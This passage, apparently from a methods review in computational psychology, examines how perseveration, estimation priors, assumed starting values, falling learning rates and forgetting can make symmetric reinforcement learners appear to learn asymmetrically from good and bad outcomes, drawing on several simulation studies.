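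The failure above 0.5 follows from the choice rule, and more trials would not fix it. In this task a reward from one button is equally good evidence against the other, so the agent needs only one estimate, s, of the probability that the right-hand button pays. It decides on the right-hand button when s is above 0.5. Evidence for that button moves s to s + α(1 − s), which is never below α, and evidence against it moves s to (1 − α)s, which is never above 1 − α. If α is more than 0.5, a single outcome therefore always puts s on the side of 0.5 that it favours, whatever the previous estimate was. The agent decides to repeat after every reward and to switch after every miss, so a learning rate of 0.6 produces exactly the same decisions as a rate of 0.9.

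The same would be true of an agent with separate learning rates for rewards and misses if both were above 0.5. Rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would give the same choices as rates of 0.6 and 0.9, so no fit could recover the asymmetry.

A graded choice rule such as the softmax removes this obstacle, because behaviour then depends on the size of the estimate as well as on which side of 0.5 it falls. Molina-Sanchez and colleagues also used a model with one shared estimate for two opposed cues, but with a graded rule, and got good recovery from only 70 trials.

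How much this matters for people depends on their parameter values. In Ostwald and colleagues' data, this learner was the best of the three models for 16 of 60 participants. These participants' estimated slip rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, well within the workable range, but their estimated learning rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated new data from the fitted values and refitted the model, the estimates for learning rates above 0.5 were again more scattered.

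### Two learning rates, perseveration and a prior

The hybrid model has more to estimate. Besides α+, α− and β, it gives each option a choice trace, C, which rises by a fraction τ of its distance to 1 when the agent chooses the option and falls by the same fraction of its distance to 0 when it doesn't. The trace enters the softmax next to the value:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_A - Q_B)\; -\; \varphi (C_A - C_B)}}$$

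Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted this model to every participant in their ten experiments, simulated 40 new data sets from each participant's estimates and refitted the model to each one. They did this once with MAP estimation, which the original studies had used, and once with maximum likelihood. In tasks with full feedback, the two learning rates apply to confirming and disconfirming outcomes.

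| Average of estimate minus truth | MAP | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Perseveration strength φ | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Learning asymmetry α+ − α− | +0.031 | −0.013 |

Both methods underestimated perseveration, and MAP also overestimated the asymmetry. MAP's error of 0.031 is small relative to the possible range of a learning rate but about a third of the typical human asymmetry. Maximum likelihood made a smaller error and understated the asymmetry. The two results are not strictly comparable, because each method was tested on agents built from its own estimates. If anything, this favours MAP, because the prior had already pulled its agents' values of φ towards zero. A revised version of *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* keeps the claim that existing methods can find a learning asymmetry in symmetric agents that perseverate.

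The prior on φ explains much of the MAP result. It is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it subtracts a penalty of φ²/2 from the log-likelihood. In the full-feedback experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, a model with perseveration and a single learning rate gave an average φ of 2.43 under maximum likelihood. The penalty for that value is 2.95, and lowering φ to 1.5 would cut it to 1.13. But the smaller φ predicts less repetition than the participant shows. The fit can make up some of the shortfall by lowering α−, because an agent that barely learns from bad outcomes also repeats its choices. The prior on the learning rates is almost flat, so moving α− from 0.49 to 0.40 adds only about 0.004 to the penalty. The highest-scoring fit under these priors therefore combines too little perseveration with a false asymmetry, even when perseveration alone predicts the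 choices slightly better.

An approximation shows how the pull depends on the amount of data. If maximum likelihood would give φ with a standard error of s, and the likelihood has the shape of a normal curve near its peak, then

$$\hat\varphi_{\mathrm{MAP}} \approx \frac{\hat\varphi_{\mathrm{ML}}}{1 + s^2}$$

With a standard error of 0.5, an estimate of 2.43 shrinks to 1.94. Four times as many trials would halve the standard error, and the estimate would then shrink only to 2.29. The standard error is large when other parameters can reproduce the effect of φ, as they can here.

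The prior on φ can't be the only cause of the error in the MAP estimates. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also simulated agents with neither perseveration nor asymmetry, for which a prior centred on zero is correct. The MAP estimates still tended to show a small positive asymmetry, while the maximum likelihood estimates had no consistent error in either direction. The priors on the other parameters probably contribute.

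The choice of estimator also changes what a researcher would report about people. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted the hybrid model to the participants' own choices, MAP estimated less perseveration and more asymmetry than maximum likelihood did.

### How many trials it takes

Maximum likelihood guarantees unbiased estimates only as the amount of data grows without limit. To find out how much data is enough, Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated agents that perseverate and learn symmetrically (α = 0.49, β = 1.79, τ = 0.38, φ = 2.43). The hybrid model contains such agents as a special case, so a perfect fit would return equal learning rates. The agents performed Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback task in sessions of 96 trials. Vidal-Perez and colleagues varied the number of sessions from one to about a hundred and fitted 4,000 simulated data sets at each length.

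The false asymmetry shrank quickly at first as the data sets grew, but it remained statistically significant until they reached about 7,000 trials, or about 100,000 with MAP. Most of the re-examined experiments had a few hundred trials per participant, and none had more than 720.

These thresholds are stricter than most studies need, because with 4,000 simulations even a tiny average error is statistically significant. If single estimates of the asymmetry had a standard deviation of 0.1, the test would detect an average error of about 0.003, which is too small to notice in a study of 20 people. A researcher could therefore tolerate the bias with far fewer than 7,000 trials, though probably not with 200. The thresholds also come from only one task and one set of parameter values.

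Recruiting more participants does not replace longer sessions. Averaging over more people reduces random error but not a bias that affects everyone. Suppose the fit inflates each person's asymmetry by 0.03 and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 symmetric learners, this bias is only two thirds of the standard error of the mean and would usually go unnoticed. With 500, it is more than three times the standard error, and the researcher would probably report a positivity bias.

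In small data sets, the estimate of α+ was somewhat too low, but it settled at the true value with more than about 600 trials. The estimate of α− was lower still and took about 9,000 trials to settle. The false asymmetry in these simulations therefore came from underestimating how much the agent learned from disconfirming outcomes. This pattern resembles the neglect of bad news that Lefebvre and colleagues reported in their optimists.

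The difference is most likely due to overlap with perseveration. Any learner should tend to repeat its choice after a confirming outcome, so there is little extra repetition for a higher α+ to explain, but repeats after a disconfirming outcome lower the estimate of α−. The fit can attribute those repeats to φ instead only if disconfirming outcomes occur at different levels of the choice trace, such as just after a switch and late in a long run of the same choice. The effects of past outcomes and past choices also fade at similar speeds, which makes them hard to separate. From one trial to the next, an old outcome keeps 51% of its influence on the values and an old choice keeps 62% of its influence on the trace.

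Disconfirming outcomes are also rarer. If one option is rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the agent picks the better one on four trials out of five, only 35% of the outcomes it sees are disconfirming. But each disconfirming outcome is more surprising than a confirming one and changes the values more. This counteracts the effect of rarity, which may therefore matter less than the overlap.

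### Hierarchical fits

A hierarchical Bayesian fit estimates all participants together. It treats each person's parameters as draws from a group distribution, whose mean and spread it also estimates from the data. Individual estimates then shrink towards the group average instead of a value the researcher fixed in advance. If most participants perseverate with φ near 2, estimates shrink towards 2, and the error caused by a prior centred on zero should largely disappear.

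Pooling might reduce the remaining bias too, because twenty people with 192 trials each provide 3,840 trials for estimating the group averages. But this works only if the assumed group distribution resembles the real one. Shrinkage also compresses differences between people, which is a drawback for studies that relate an individual's asymmetry to age or symptoms.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works for α+ and α−, and recovery tests of hierarchical fits that target α+ − α− are hard to find. *On State Representations and Behavioural Modelling Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Siljebråt, 2022) compared ways of fitting learning models and concluded that the best methods for identifying which model had generated the data relied on maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian inference. Identifying the right model is a different task from estimating the difference between two learning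 rates within it, so the same methods may not be best for both. A researcher who relies on a hierarchical fit to estimate this difference should run a recovery test that includes symmetric agents that perseverate as strongly as the participants seem to.

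## Agents that repeat choices and are mistaken for agents that favour gains

Perseveration, the tendency to repeat recent choices, is the best-studied reason why a model fit shows a learning asymmetry in an agent that has none. It can come from habit, while the opposite tendency, avoiding recent choices, can come from a preference for novelty. Both tendencies can distort estimated learning rates.

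The hybrid model keeps track of repetition with a choice trace, C, for each option, which it updates at the rate τ:

$$C_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow C_{\text{chosen}} + \tau\,(1 - C_{\text{chosen}}), \qquad C_{\text{unchosen}} \leftarrow C_{\text{unchosen}} + \tau\,(0 - C_{\text{unchosen}})$$

With τ = 0.4 and both traces starting at 0, choosing A three times in a row raises its trace to 0.40, then 0.64, then 0.78. If the agent then picks B once, A's trace falls to 0.47 and B's rises to 0.40, so A's trace is still slightly higher.

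The softmax rule for values and traces is easiest to follow in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of P(A) divided by P(B), because the two influences then simply add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) + \varphi\,(C_A - C_B)$$

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of choosing A, log-odds of 1 to 73% and log-odds of 2 to 88%. A positive φ makes the agent repeat its choices and a negative φ makes it avoid repeating them. Sugawara and Katahira use this rule. The first version of the preprint by Vidal-Perez and colleagues prints a formula with a separate exponential for each influence, which would give two equally attractive options a probability of one third each. The formula is probably a typing error, because they describe the rule as a weighted sum. Anyone rebuilding their agents should use the sum.

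### How repetition turns into a false asymmetry

An agent with α = 0.2, β = 5, φ = 1.5 and τ = 0.4 chooses A in a task that gives a reward of 1 or nothing, with both values starting at 0.5. A reward raises A's value by 0.1, which adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A again. A miss lowers the value by 0.1 and subtracts 0.5. The choice trace adds 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in both cases. The log-odds are therefore 1.1 after a reward and 0.1 after a miss, so the agent repeats A 75% of the time after a reward and 52% after a miss.

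Suppose a researcher fits a model with α+ and α− but no φ, and keeps β at 5. A reward changes the log-odds by 5 × 0.5 × α+, so α+ has to be 0.44 to give 1.1. A miss changes them by −5 × 0.5 × α−, so α− would have to be −0.04 to give +0.1. Learning rates can't be negative, so the best available value is 0. The agent learned from both rewards and misses at a rate of 0.2, but the fit gives rates of 0.44 for rewards and 0 for misses.

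The same steps give a general result for the first choice after an outcome. Without a floor at zero, the learning rates that reproduce the agent's behaviour are

$$\alpha^+ = \alpha + \frac{2\varphi\tau}{\beta}, \qquad \alpha^- = \alpha - \frac{2\varphi\tau}{\beta}$$

Perseveration thus raises one estimate and lowers the other by the same amount. The false difference between them, 4φτ/β, increases with the strength of perseveration and decreases as agents' choices follow their values more strictly. The difference has the opposite sign when φ is negative.

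An asymmetric model also imitates choice repetition well over longer histories. The table shows the probability of choosing A again for three agents with β = 5 that have so far chosen only A.

| Outcomes of A so far | Equal rates (0.2), no perseveration | Equal rates (0.2), φ = 1.5 | α+ = 0.44, α− = 0, no perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Miss | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
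| Three rewards | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three misses | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Reward, then four misses | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The perseverating agent and the asymmetric agent differ clearly only in the last row. The asymmetric agent keeps the value it learned from the first reward, while the perseverating agent gradually lowers its estimate of A and keeps choosing it mostly because it tends to repeat its choices. Such histories are uncommon: after a first reward, the perseverating agent has about a 6% chance of making four unrewarded choices of A in a row if A is rewarded 25% of the time, and less than a one in a thousand chance if A is rewarded 75% of the time.

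Katahira (2018) simulated agents that learned symmetrically but repeated their choices. When he fitted them with a model that had two learning rates and no perseveration, the estimated rates differed. The two kinds of agent are easy to confuse because asymmetric learners also repeat their choices. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) lists choice hysteresis, the repetition of earlier choices despite contrary evidence, among the main behavioural consequences of learning more from confirming outcomes.

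Adding φ to the model can fix this, but not with the first choices alone. After one outcome, there are only two relevant probabilities, that of repeating after a reward and that of repeating after a miss. The hybrid model has three quantities to explain them, βα+, βα− and φτ, so many combinations fit equally well. Longer histories are needed to estimate how much of the repetition comes from each mechanism.

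### A memory for more than one choice

The perseveration term also has to include enough past choices. Sugawara and Katahira point out that Palminteri and colleagues' model with a parameter for repeating choices included only the most recent choice between the same two symbols, which amounts to fixing τ at 1. That model's worse BIC therefore may not rule out perseveration as the source of the confirmation bias Palminteri and colleagues reported.

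An agent with τ = 0.4 that has chosen A three times and then B once still has a slightly higher choice trace for A. In a model with τ = 1, only the latest choice counts, so the trace favours only B. If the agent then returns to A, the model's perseveration term makes that choice less likely, and unequal learning rates can compensate by preserving A's earlier lead in value. Katahira (2018) had already found that the influence of older choices biases learning-rate estimates. In Sugawara and Katahira's experiment with people, the estimated asymmetry persisted when the hybrid model included only the last choice and disappeared when it included earlier ones.

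### What the hybrid model recovered

Sugawara and Katahira tested whether a model with both mechanisms can separate them, using the simulated agents described earlier, which either learned at unequal rates or perseverated, but not both. All had β = 0.3, a low value that probably reflects the scale of the outcomes (+10 or −10 points). Each simulated session had 960 trials, compared with 96 in the human version of the task. Each kind of agent produced 100 data sets with partial feedback and 100 with full feedback. In the full-feedback sets, the unequal rates applied to confirming and disconfirming outcomes.

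Sugawara and Katahira fitted three models to each data set: an asymmetry model with separate learning rates but no φ, a perseveration model with φ but a single learning rate, and the hybrid model.

| True agent | Asymmetry model | Perseveration model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| α+ = 0.5, α− = 0.2, φ = 0 | True asymmetry | False positive φ | Same asymmetry as the asymmetry model, much less false φ |
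| α+ = 0.2, α− = 0.5, φ = 0 | True asymmetry | False negative φ | Same asymmetry as the asymmetry model, much less false φ |
| α+ = α− = 0.5, φ = 1.5 | False positivity bias | True perseveration | Same φ as the perseveration model, much less false asymmetry |

Each simpler model therefore gave a false result when fitted to agents with the mechanism that model lacked. With partial feedback, the test statistics put the average false asymmetry in the perseverating agents at about 1.7 standard deviations above zero. If the estimates followed a normal curve, about 95% of data sets would show a false asymmetry above zero. With full feedback, the average was more than four standard deviations from zero, so almost every data set would show the error.

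The opposite error, in which an agent with a real positivity bias appears to perseverate, was less consistent when feedback was partial. The average false φ was about 1.3 standard deviations above zero with partial feedback and almost 11 with full feedback. With full feedback, a confirmation bias affects the values of both options and drives them apart, so the agent repeats its choices more and the fitted φ rises. For agents that learned more from bad news, the false φ was negative, because they gave up on options more readily than a symmetric learner would.

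The hybrid model largely avoided both errors. For the asymmetric agents, its estimate of the asymmetry did not differ significantly from that of the asymmetry model, the correct model for them. For the perseverating agents, its estimate of φ matched that of the perseveration model. Sugawara and Katahira also simulated agents with both φ = 1.5 and unequal learning rates, and reported that the hybrid model identified both properties. They concluded that it captures the process behind the choices without estimation bias.

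That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. With 100 data sets per agent, an average error in the asymmetry below about 0.02 would usually go undetected, assuming that single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the model comparison, the true model scored best for every kind of agent except those that combined perseveration with confirmation bias under full feedback, for which the three models' scores did not differ significantly. Researchers would most want to recognise this combination, since people may well have both tendencies.

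### Symmetric agents built from real participants

Vidal-Perez and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that everyone learns symmetrically and merely repeats choices. For each participant in their ten experiments, they fitted a model with one learning rate and a choice trace, simulated 1,001 data sets from the fitted values and fitted the hybrid model to each data set. Any difference between α+ and α− in these fits was spurious because the simulated agents had only one learning rate.

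Some of the experiments gave partial feedback and others gave full feedback, and the chances of reward ranged from 10% to 90%. Three of them mixed free choices with trials on which participants watched someone else choose, and in another, participants chose one of the options by not pressing a key.

With MAP estimation, the simulated agents showed a significant false bias towards positive or confirming outcomes in nine of the ten designs. In the tenth, the design with the unpressed key, the bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The normalised asymmetry was significant in all ten. The hybrid model also underestimated φ, as expected if the learning rates were accounting for part of the repetition. Giving chosen and unchosen options their own pairs of learning rates did not solve the problem. Maximum likelihood estimation reduced the false asymmetry, but its average across the ten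 experiments was still significantly above zero (p = 0.028).

With so many simulations, the test can detect a false asymmetry that noise would often hide in a real study, where each participant does the experiment once. The result shows a consistent error in one direction, but it doesn't mean that nine out of ten such studies would report a bias in a group of symmetric learners.

Simulating agents from the fitted symmetric model can exaggerate how much asymmetry perseveration alone would produce. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations show that when a model with only one learning rate is fitted to choices made with a true positivity bias, the bias appears as perseveration. If some participants really did learn more from confirming outcomes, the symmetric model would have overestimated their perseveration parameter, φ, and agents built from those estimates would repeat their choices more than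 habit alone makes the participants do. The symmetric model did give participants higher values of φ than the hybrid model did, though the hybrid model's own tendency to underestimate φ could also explain the gap. Simulating these agents is therefore a good way to test whether symmetric learners could have produced an observed asymmetry. It is less suitable for estimating how much of the asymmetry is false, because it assumes that all of it is.

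### Strong repeaters and strong avoiders

The size of the error depends on how strongly the agent perseverates. To measure this, Vidal-Perez and colleagues took the average symmetric learner from Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback experiment and varied φ from −7 to 7 in steps of 0.25, leaving the other parameters unchanged. They simulated 1,001 data sets at each step and fitted the hybrid model by maximum likelihood.

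The false confirmation bias increased with φ. Agents with a positive φ appeared to have a strong confirmation bias, but those with a negative φ appeared to have only a weak bias in the opposite direction.

A plausible reason is that unequal learning rates can imitate repetition much better than alternation. A long run of the same choice only requires one option's estimated value to stay higher, and a low learning rate for disconfirming outcomes helps keep it higher. Constant alternation would require the higher-valued option to change on every trial. But when the chosen option is rewarded and the other isn't, no combination of learning rates can lower the chosen option's value relative to the other's. Only a negative φ can then explain regular switching after such trials, and this is the correct explanation.

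A group can therefore have a positive average false asymmetry even when its average φ is negative. As an invented example, suppose five people have φ = 3 and a false asymmetry of 0.08 each, and five others have φ = −5 and a false asymmetry of −0.01 each. The group's average φ is −1, so its members tend on average to avoid repeating choices. Its average false asymmetry is 0.035, because the repeaters' errors are larger than the avoiders'.

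Vidal-Perez and colleagues confirmed this with 2,000 symmetric agents with φ values spread evenly between −10 and 8, again averaging −1. The hybrid model gave them an average confirmation bias of 0.04, which is not trivial compared with the human average of about 0.1. A researcher therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that a group's average φ is zero or negative.

However, the spread of φ in this simulation was extreme. An agent with φ = 8 and two equally valued options repeats its first choice about 95% of the time, and after three identical choices it does so more than 99% of the time. An agent with φ = −10 almost always alternates. A real group is unlikely to contain so many people who repeat or alternate this strongly, so the false asymmetry in a group that avoids repetition on average would probably be smaller than 0.04.

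The false asymmetry depends on choice noise as well as perseveration, and is largest when choices are noisy (low β). This agrees with the formula for the model without φ, which has β in the denominator. When values have little influence on choices, the learning rates can change a lot without making the predictions much worse, so fitting can adjust them more freely to account for repetition.

### Why the two sets of simulations disagree

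Sugawara and Katahira found that the hybrid model separates the two mechanisms, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues, who tested it under quite different conditions, found that it does not separate them completely.

| | Sugawara and Katahira | Vidal-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One design, with partial and full feedback | Ten published experiments |
| Symmetric agents | One setting, with φ = 1.5 | One agent per participant, with fitted values |
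| Trials | 960 per session | 96 to 720 in total |
| Simulated data sets | 100 per kind of feedback | 1,001 per participant |
| Estimation | MAP, with a variance of 5 for the prior on φ | MAP, with a variance of 1 for the prior on φ, and maximum likelihood |

The task explains little of the disagreement. One of the ten experiments is Sugawara and Katahira's own, which gave both kinds of feedback. The symmetric agents modelled on its participants also showed a false asymmetry, but these agents completed only 192 trials, as the participants had.

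The number of trials is probably the main reason, since a false asymmetry of this kind shrinks with more data. The priors also contributed. A prior with a variance of 5 penalises a φ of 1.5 by about 0.2 points of log-likelihood, compared with 1.1 points when the variance is 1, so Sugawara and Katahira's fits were less likely to underestimate φ.

The choice of agents also made their test easier to pass. All their perseverating agents had the same moderate φ, whereas fitted values differ from person to person and can be considerably higher. Because the error is lopsided, a group with widely spread values of φ can show a larger false asymmetry than a single agent with the group's average φ, so testing one typical agent would not reveal the larger asymmetry.

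The two findings are compatible. Sugawara and Katahira showed that perseveration and asymmetric learning affect choices differently enough for a fit to separate them, given the right equations and plenty of data, but that a fit without a gradual perseveration term can go badly wrong. Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that adding this term doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate in experiments of normal length. A researcher with 200 trials per participant should therefore include the term but should not assume that any remaining asymmetry is free of perseveration.

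### The reverse check

Both papers report similar results for agents that learn asymmetrically and don't perseverate. In Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, the hybrid model recovered the asymmetry and largely removed the false φ that the perseveration model had produced. Vidal-Perez and colleagues ran the same check with agents built from participants' fitted learning rates, and the hybrid model did not turn their confirmation bias into false perseveration. If anything, the estimates of φ were slightly too low, and significantly negative in six of the ten designs.

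The error is thus mostly one-way, but the priors may partly explain this. Both checks used MAP estimation with a prior centred on φ = 0, which makes spurious perseveration less likely, while the nearly flat priors on the learning rates do little to prevent a spurious asymmetry. Repeating the checks with maximum likelihood would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

If a researcher fits the hybrid model with these priors to participants who tend to repeat their choices and finds α+ above α−, perseveration could have produced some or all of the difference. The opposite result deserves more trust, because perseveration would have pushed the estimates the other way and so is unlikely to explain it.

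## Starting values and other learning rules that imitate an asymmetry

Perseveration can make a symmetric learner's fitted learning rates unequal, and so can any other feature that the fitted model omits if it changes how often the agent repeats a choice after a reward or a miss. Researchers have shown this by simulation for starting values and for learning rates that fall over time. There is less evidence for forgetting, updates of the unchosen option, noisy updates and actor–critic agents, and most of it is arithmetic on a few trials.

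### A wrong starting value

Researchers usually set Q0 by convention, so it can easily differ from the agent's true starting value.

Suppose an agent has α = 0.2 and β = 5, gives both options a starting value (Q0) of 0.5, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 on each trial. The researcher has the right α and β but assumes that Q0 is 0.

| Trial | Choice | Outcome | True error | True new value | Error if Q0 = 0 | New value if Q0 = 0 |
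|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | B | 0 | −0.60 | 0.48 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The assumed starting value makes every positive error too large and every negative error too small. The first miss produces an error of zero, so the model doesn't update after it, whatever the value of α−. After trial 1 the agent has a 38% chance of choosing A again, but the model predicts 50%.

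The fitted learning rates compensate for the wrong starting value. A first reward from A raises the agent's log-odds of choosing A by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The model computes an error of 1 instead of 0.5, so an α+ of only 0.1 produces the same rise. If A then gives a miss, its true value falls to 0.48, slightly below that of the untried option. In the model, A's value can't fall below the untried option's value of zero, even with α− = 1. The best fit therefore tends to have too low an α+ and too high an α−, and the agent appears to learn more from negative errors than from positive ones. If the true starting value is lower than the assumed one, the bias is reversed.

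The effect resembles that of perseveration. If the true starting value exceeds the assumed one by d, and the agent has chosen A n_A times and B n_B times, the model with the correct α misjudges the gap between the two values by

$$(Q_A - Q_B)_{\text{true}} - (Q_A - Q_B)_{\text{model}} = d\left[(1-\alpha)^{n_A} - (1-\alpha)^{n_B}\right]$$

This is zero when the agent has chosen both options equally often, as after trials 2 and 4. If it has chosen A more often, the bracket is negative and the agent favours A less than the model predicts. A starting value higher than the model assumes therefore looks like a tendency to avoid familiar options, while a lower one looks like a tendency to repeat choices.

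The starting value's influence fades only for options the agent keeps choosing. With α = 0.2, if the agent tries an option once and then avoids it, the starting value keeps 80% of its original weight in that option's estimated value. In the example, after ten choices of A and one of B, the model would overestimate the log-odds of choosing A by 1.7.

In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, Ni, Sun and Li simulated every combination of five starting values (Q0) from 0 to 1 and seven pairs of learning rates from (0.1, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.1). They generated 30 data sets of 30 participants for each combination, or 1,050 data sets per task. They fitted each data set twice, once with Q0 fixed at 0.5 and once with Q0 as a free parameter.

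With Q0 fixed, the fits overestimated α+ and underestimated α− when the true starting value was below 0.5, and did the reverse when it was above 0.5. This error made agents with equal learning rates appear asymmetric and sometimes reversed the direction of a real asymmetry. The results were similar in a task with stable payoffs and in one where the payoffs drifted over 100 trials. Fitting Q0 as a free parameter removed the error, but this was a best case because the fitted model was the one that had generated the choices.

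The assumption about Q0 also changed what Ni and colleagues found in people. In their first experiment, with 27 participants, the two learning rates did not differ significantly when Q0 was fixed at the midpoint, but α− was larger than α+ for both gains and losses when Q0 was free. Estimates from the two models were highly correlated across participants (0.83 to 0.96), so the assumption matters less for ranking people than for deciding which rate is larger.

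The estimated starting values were low, at 0.17 for gains (on a scale from 0 to 1) and −0.82 for losses (on a scale from −1 to 0). None of the models included perseveration. Since a low starting value also makes an agent repeat its choices, the free Q0 may have absorbed some of the participants' perseveration, which could have distorted the estimated learning rates. Fitting this model to symmetric agents that perseverate would show how serious the problem is.

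### Why a symmetric agent can learn wins better than losses

A common experiment uses one pair of symbols for wins and another for losses. In the win pair, one symbol wins a point 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the loss pair, one symbol loses a point 80% of the time and the other 20%. All other outcomes are zero. People tend to choose the better symbol more often in the win pair, even though the design looks symmetric.

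A standard learner with one learning rate, a softmax and starting values of zero does the same. Simulations with parameters fitted to 191 participants reproduced the human pattern. The difference shrank but did not disappear with the parameters that earned the most in the task (α = 0.27, β = 9.02), so it doesn't depend on learning badly.

This happens because a softmax agent mostly chooses the symbol that currently looks better, so its estimate for the other symbol stays close to zero. The table gives the average learned values for α = 0.2 after the agent has chosen the better symbol 15 times and the worse one 3 times in each pair.

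| | Better symbol: true, learned | Worse symbol: true, learned | Gap: true, learned | Chance of choosing the better symbol (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win pair | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.67 | 97% |
| Loss pair | −0.20, −0.19 | −0.80, −0.39 | 0.60, 0.20 | 73% |

A value near zero is too low for the worse symbol in the win pair but too high for the worse symbol in the loss pair, where the agent therefore keeps going back to it.

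Subtracting 1 from every outcome in the win pair gives the loss pair, so the two pairs are the same problem with different starting values relative to the payoffs. A starting value of zero is pessimistic in the win pair, where it is the lowest possible payoff, and optimistic in the loss pair, where it is the highest.

These simulations show a difference in accuracy, not a false difference between fitted learning rates. With the right Q0 and enough data, a fit should recover equal rates. But if a researcher sets Q0 to the midpoint of each pair (0.5 for wins and −0.5 for losses), that value is too high for the win pair and too low for the loss pair. Ni and colleagues' simulations suggest that the agent would then falsely appear to have a positivity bias for wins and a negativity bias for losses.

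Unequal sampling can distort beliefs even when the learner updates perfectly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) analyses Bayesian learners whose prior is symmetric around zero. If they take fewer samples after a bad start, most end up with a negative belief, because they collect too little evidence to correct their early bad luck. The average belief is still unbiased, since the minority with positive beliefs are further from zero. The effect disappears if the learners decide in advance how many samples to take. A researcher therefore can't conclude that people learn faster from bad outcomes just because they are pessimistic about an option.

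### Learning rates that fall over time

If reward probabilities are fixed, each new outcome should change the estimate less as evidence accumulates. A Bayesian learner that initially considers all reward probabilities equally likely behaves this way. After s rewards and f misses, it estimates an option's reward probability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Its learning rate therefore falls, as in the bandit task of Ostwald and colleagues. After n earlier outcomes, the rate is 1/(n + 3) for both rewards and misses, so it is 1/26 for the 24th outcome.

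Godara found false positivity and confirmation biases when fitting constant learning rates to agents that had falling learning rates and received full feedback. This happens because a falling learning rate and a confirmation bias both make an agent switch options less often than it would with equal, constant rates.

Godara's equations for two options that pay equally often show how this happens. Half the mean squared gap between the two values, Δ, changes from trial to trial according to

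$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)^2\,\Delta_t + p(1-p)\,\alpha_t^2$$

where p is the payoff probability. The first term pulls the values together and the second drives them apart through random differences in outcomes. For p = 0.5, the typical gap reaches 0.25 after two trials and is still 0.13 after 24. By then, one outcome moves a value by only about 0.02, so the agent seldom changes its preference. With a constant rate of 0.2 the typical gap is larger, at 0.24, but each outcome moves a value by about 0.1 and can reverse the preference much more easily. A model with constant rates can reproduce the Bayesian learner's steadiness by giving less weight to disconfirming outcomes.

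The learning rate has to start high, so that early luck separates the values, and then fall. Godara notes that some other schedules don't reduce switching. The result also applies to a simple learner that follows the same schedule, since it makes the same choices.

The fitted model had no perseveration term. The Bayesian learner is unusual mainly because it rarely switches, so in a hybrid model the perseveration parameter φ might account for some of this repetition and reduce the false asymmetry. Testing this would require another simulation.

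Godara also compared the models on the human data from Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback experiment. The Bayesian model, with one free parameter, had a slightly better average BIC than the confirmation-bias model, with three (22.1 against 23.3). But it predicted the choices less well. With 24 choices per fit, these scores correspond to a typical probability per observed choice of 0.67 for the Bayesian model and 0.75 for the confirmation-bias model, so the Bayesian model scored better because it had fewer parameters. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that models combining a bias with a falling learning rate may describe them better. The comparison does show that the assumption of constant learning rates is worth testing.

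### Forgetting

In an agent that forgets, the value of the unchosen option drifts towards a default. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* reports that models with forgetting explain the choices of humans and other animals better, and that most of these models use a default of zero. Its simulations compare groups with high and low forgetting rates to see how leaving forgetting out of the model affects the analysis of brain data. They do not address the difference between α+ and α−.

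Forgetting could create a false asymmetry as early as the first choice. Suppose an agent with α = 0.2 and β = 5 starts both options at 0.5, and the value of the unchosen option decays by a fraction f = 0.2 on each trial. If the agent chooses A and gets a reward, A rises to 0.6 and B falls to 0.4, so the log-odds of repeating A are 1. If it gets no reward, both values fall to 0.4 and the log-odds are 0. A model without forgetting needs α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0 to reproduce these log-odds. More generally, the estimates of α+ and α− after a first choice are α + f and α − f.

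Forgetting can imitate an asymmetry because it lowers the value of the unchosen option, whatever the outcome of the chosen one. The direction of the apparent asymmetry depends on the default value towards which the agent forgets. If outcomes are 0 or −1 and both values start at −0.5, forgetting towards zero makes the unchosen option more attractive, and the same model then needs α+ = 0 and α− = 0.4. An agent that forgets towards zero could therefore appear to have a positivity bias with gains and a negativity bias with losses. If values drift back to Q0 instead, forgetting has no effect on the first choice, and its later effect depends on what the agent has learned.

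Simulations that fit α+ and α− to forgetful agents over a whole experiment are hard to find. The first-choice calculation suggests that a false asymmetry is likely when the default differs from the starting value, but it doesn't show how large the asymmetry would be over a hundred trials.

### Learning about the option not chosen

With partial feedback, an agent may also update the value of the option whose outcome it didn't see. Psychologists call this a fictive update. It makes sense if the agent believes that one option is good when the other is bad. After a reward from A, such an agent raises A's value and lowers B's as though B had given nothing.

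If both values start at 0.5, a fictive update doubles every change in the gap between them. As long as the agent stays with one option, a standard model with twice the β can imitate it perfectly. After the agent switches, their choice probabilities differ, for example when the agent has α = 0.2 and β = 5 and the standard model has β = 10.

| History | Chance of choosing B again: agent with fictive updates | Chance of choosing B again: standard model |
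|---|---|---|
| Three misses from A, then a miss from B | 72% | 81% |
| Three rewards from A, then a reward from B | 28% | 19% |

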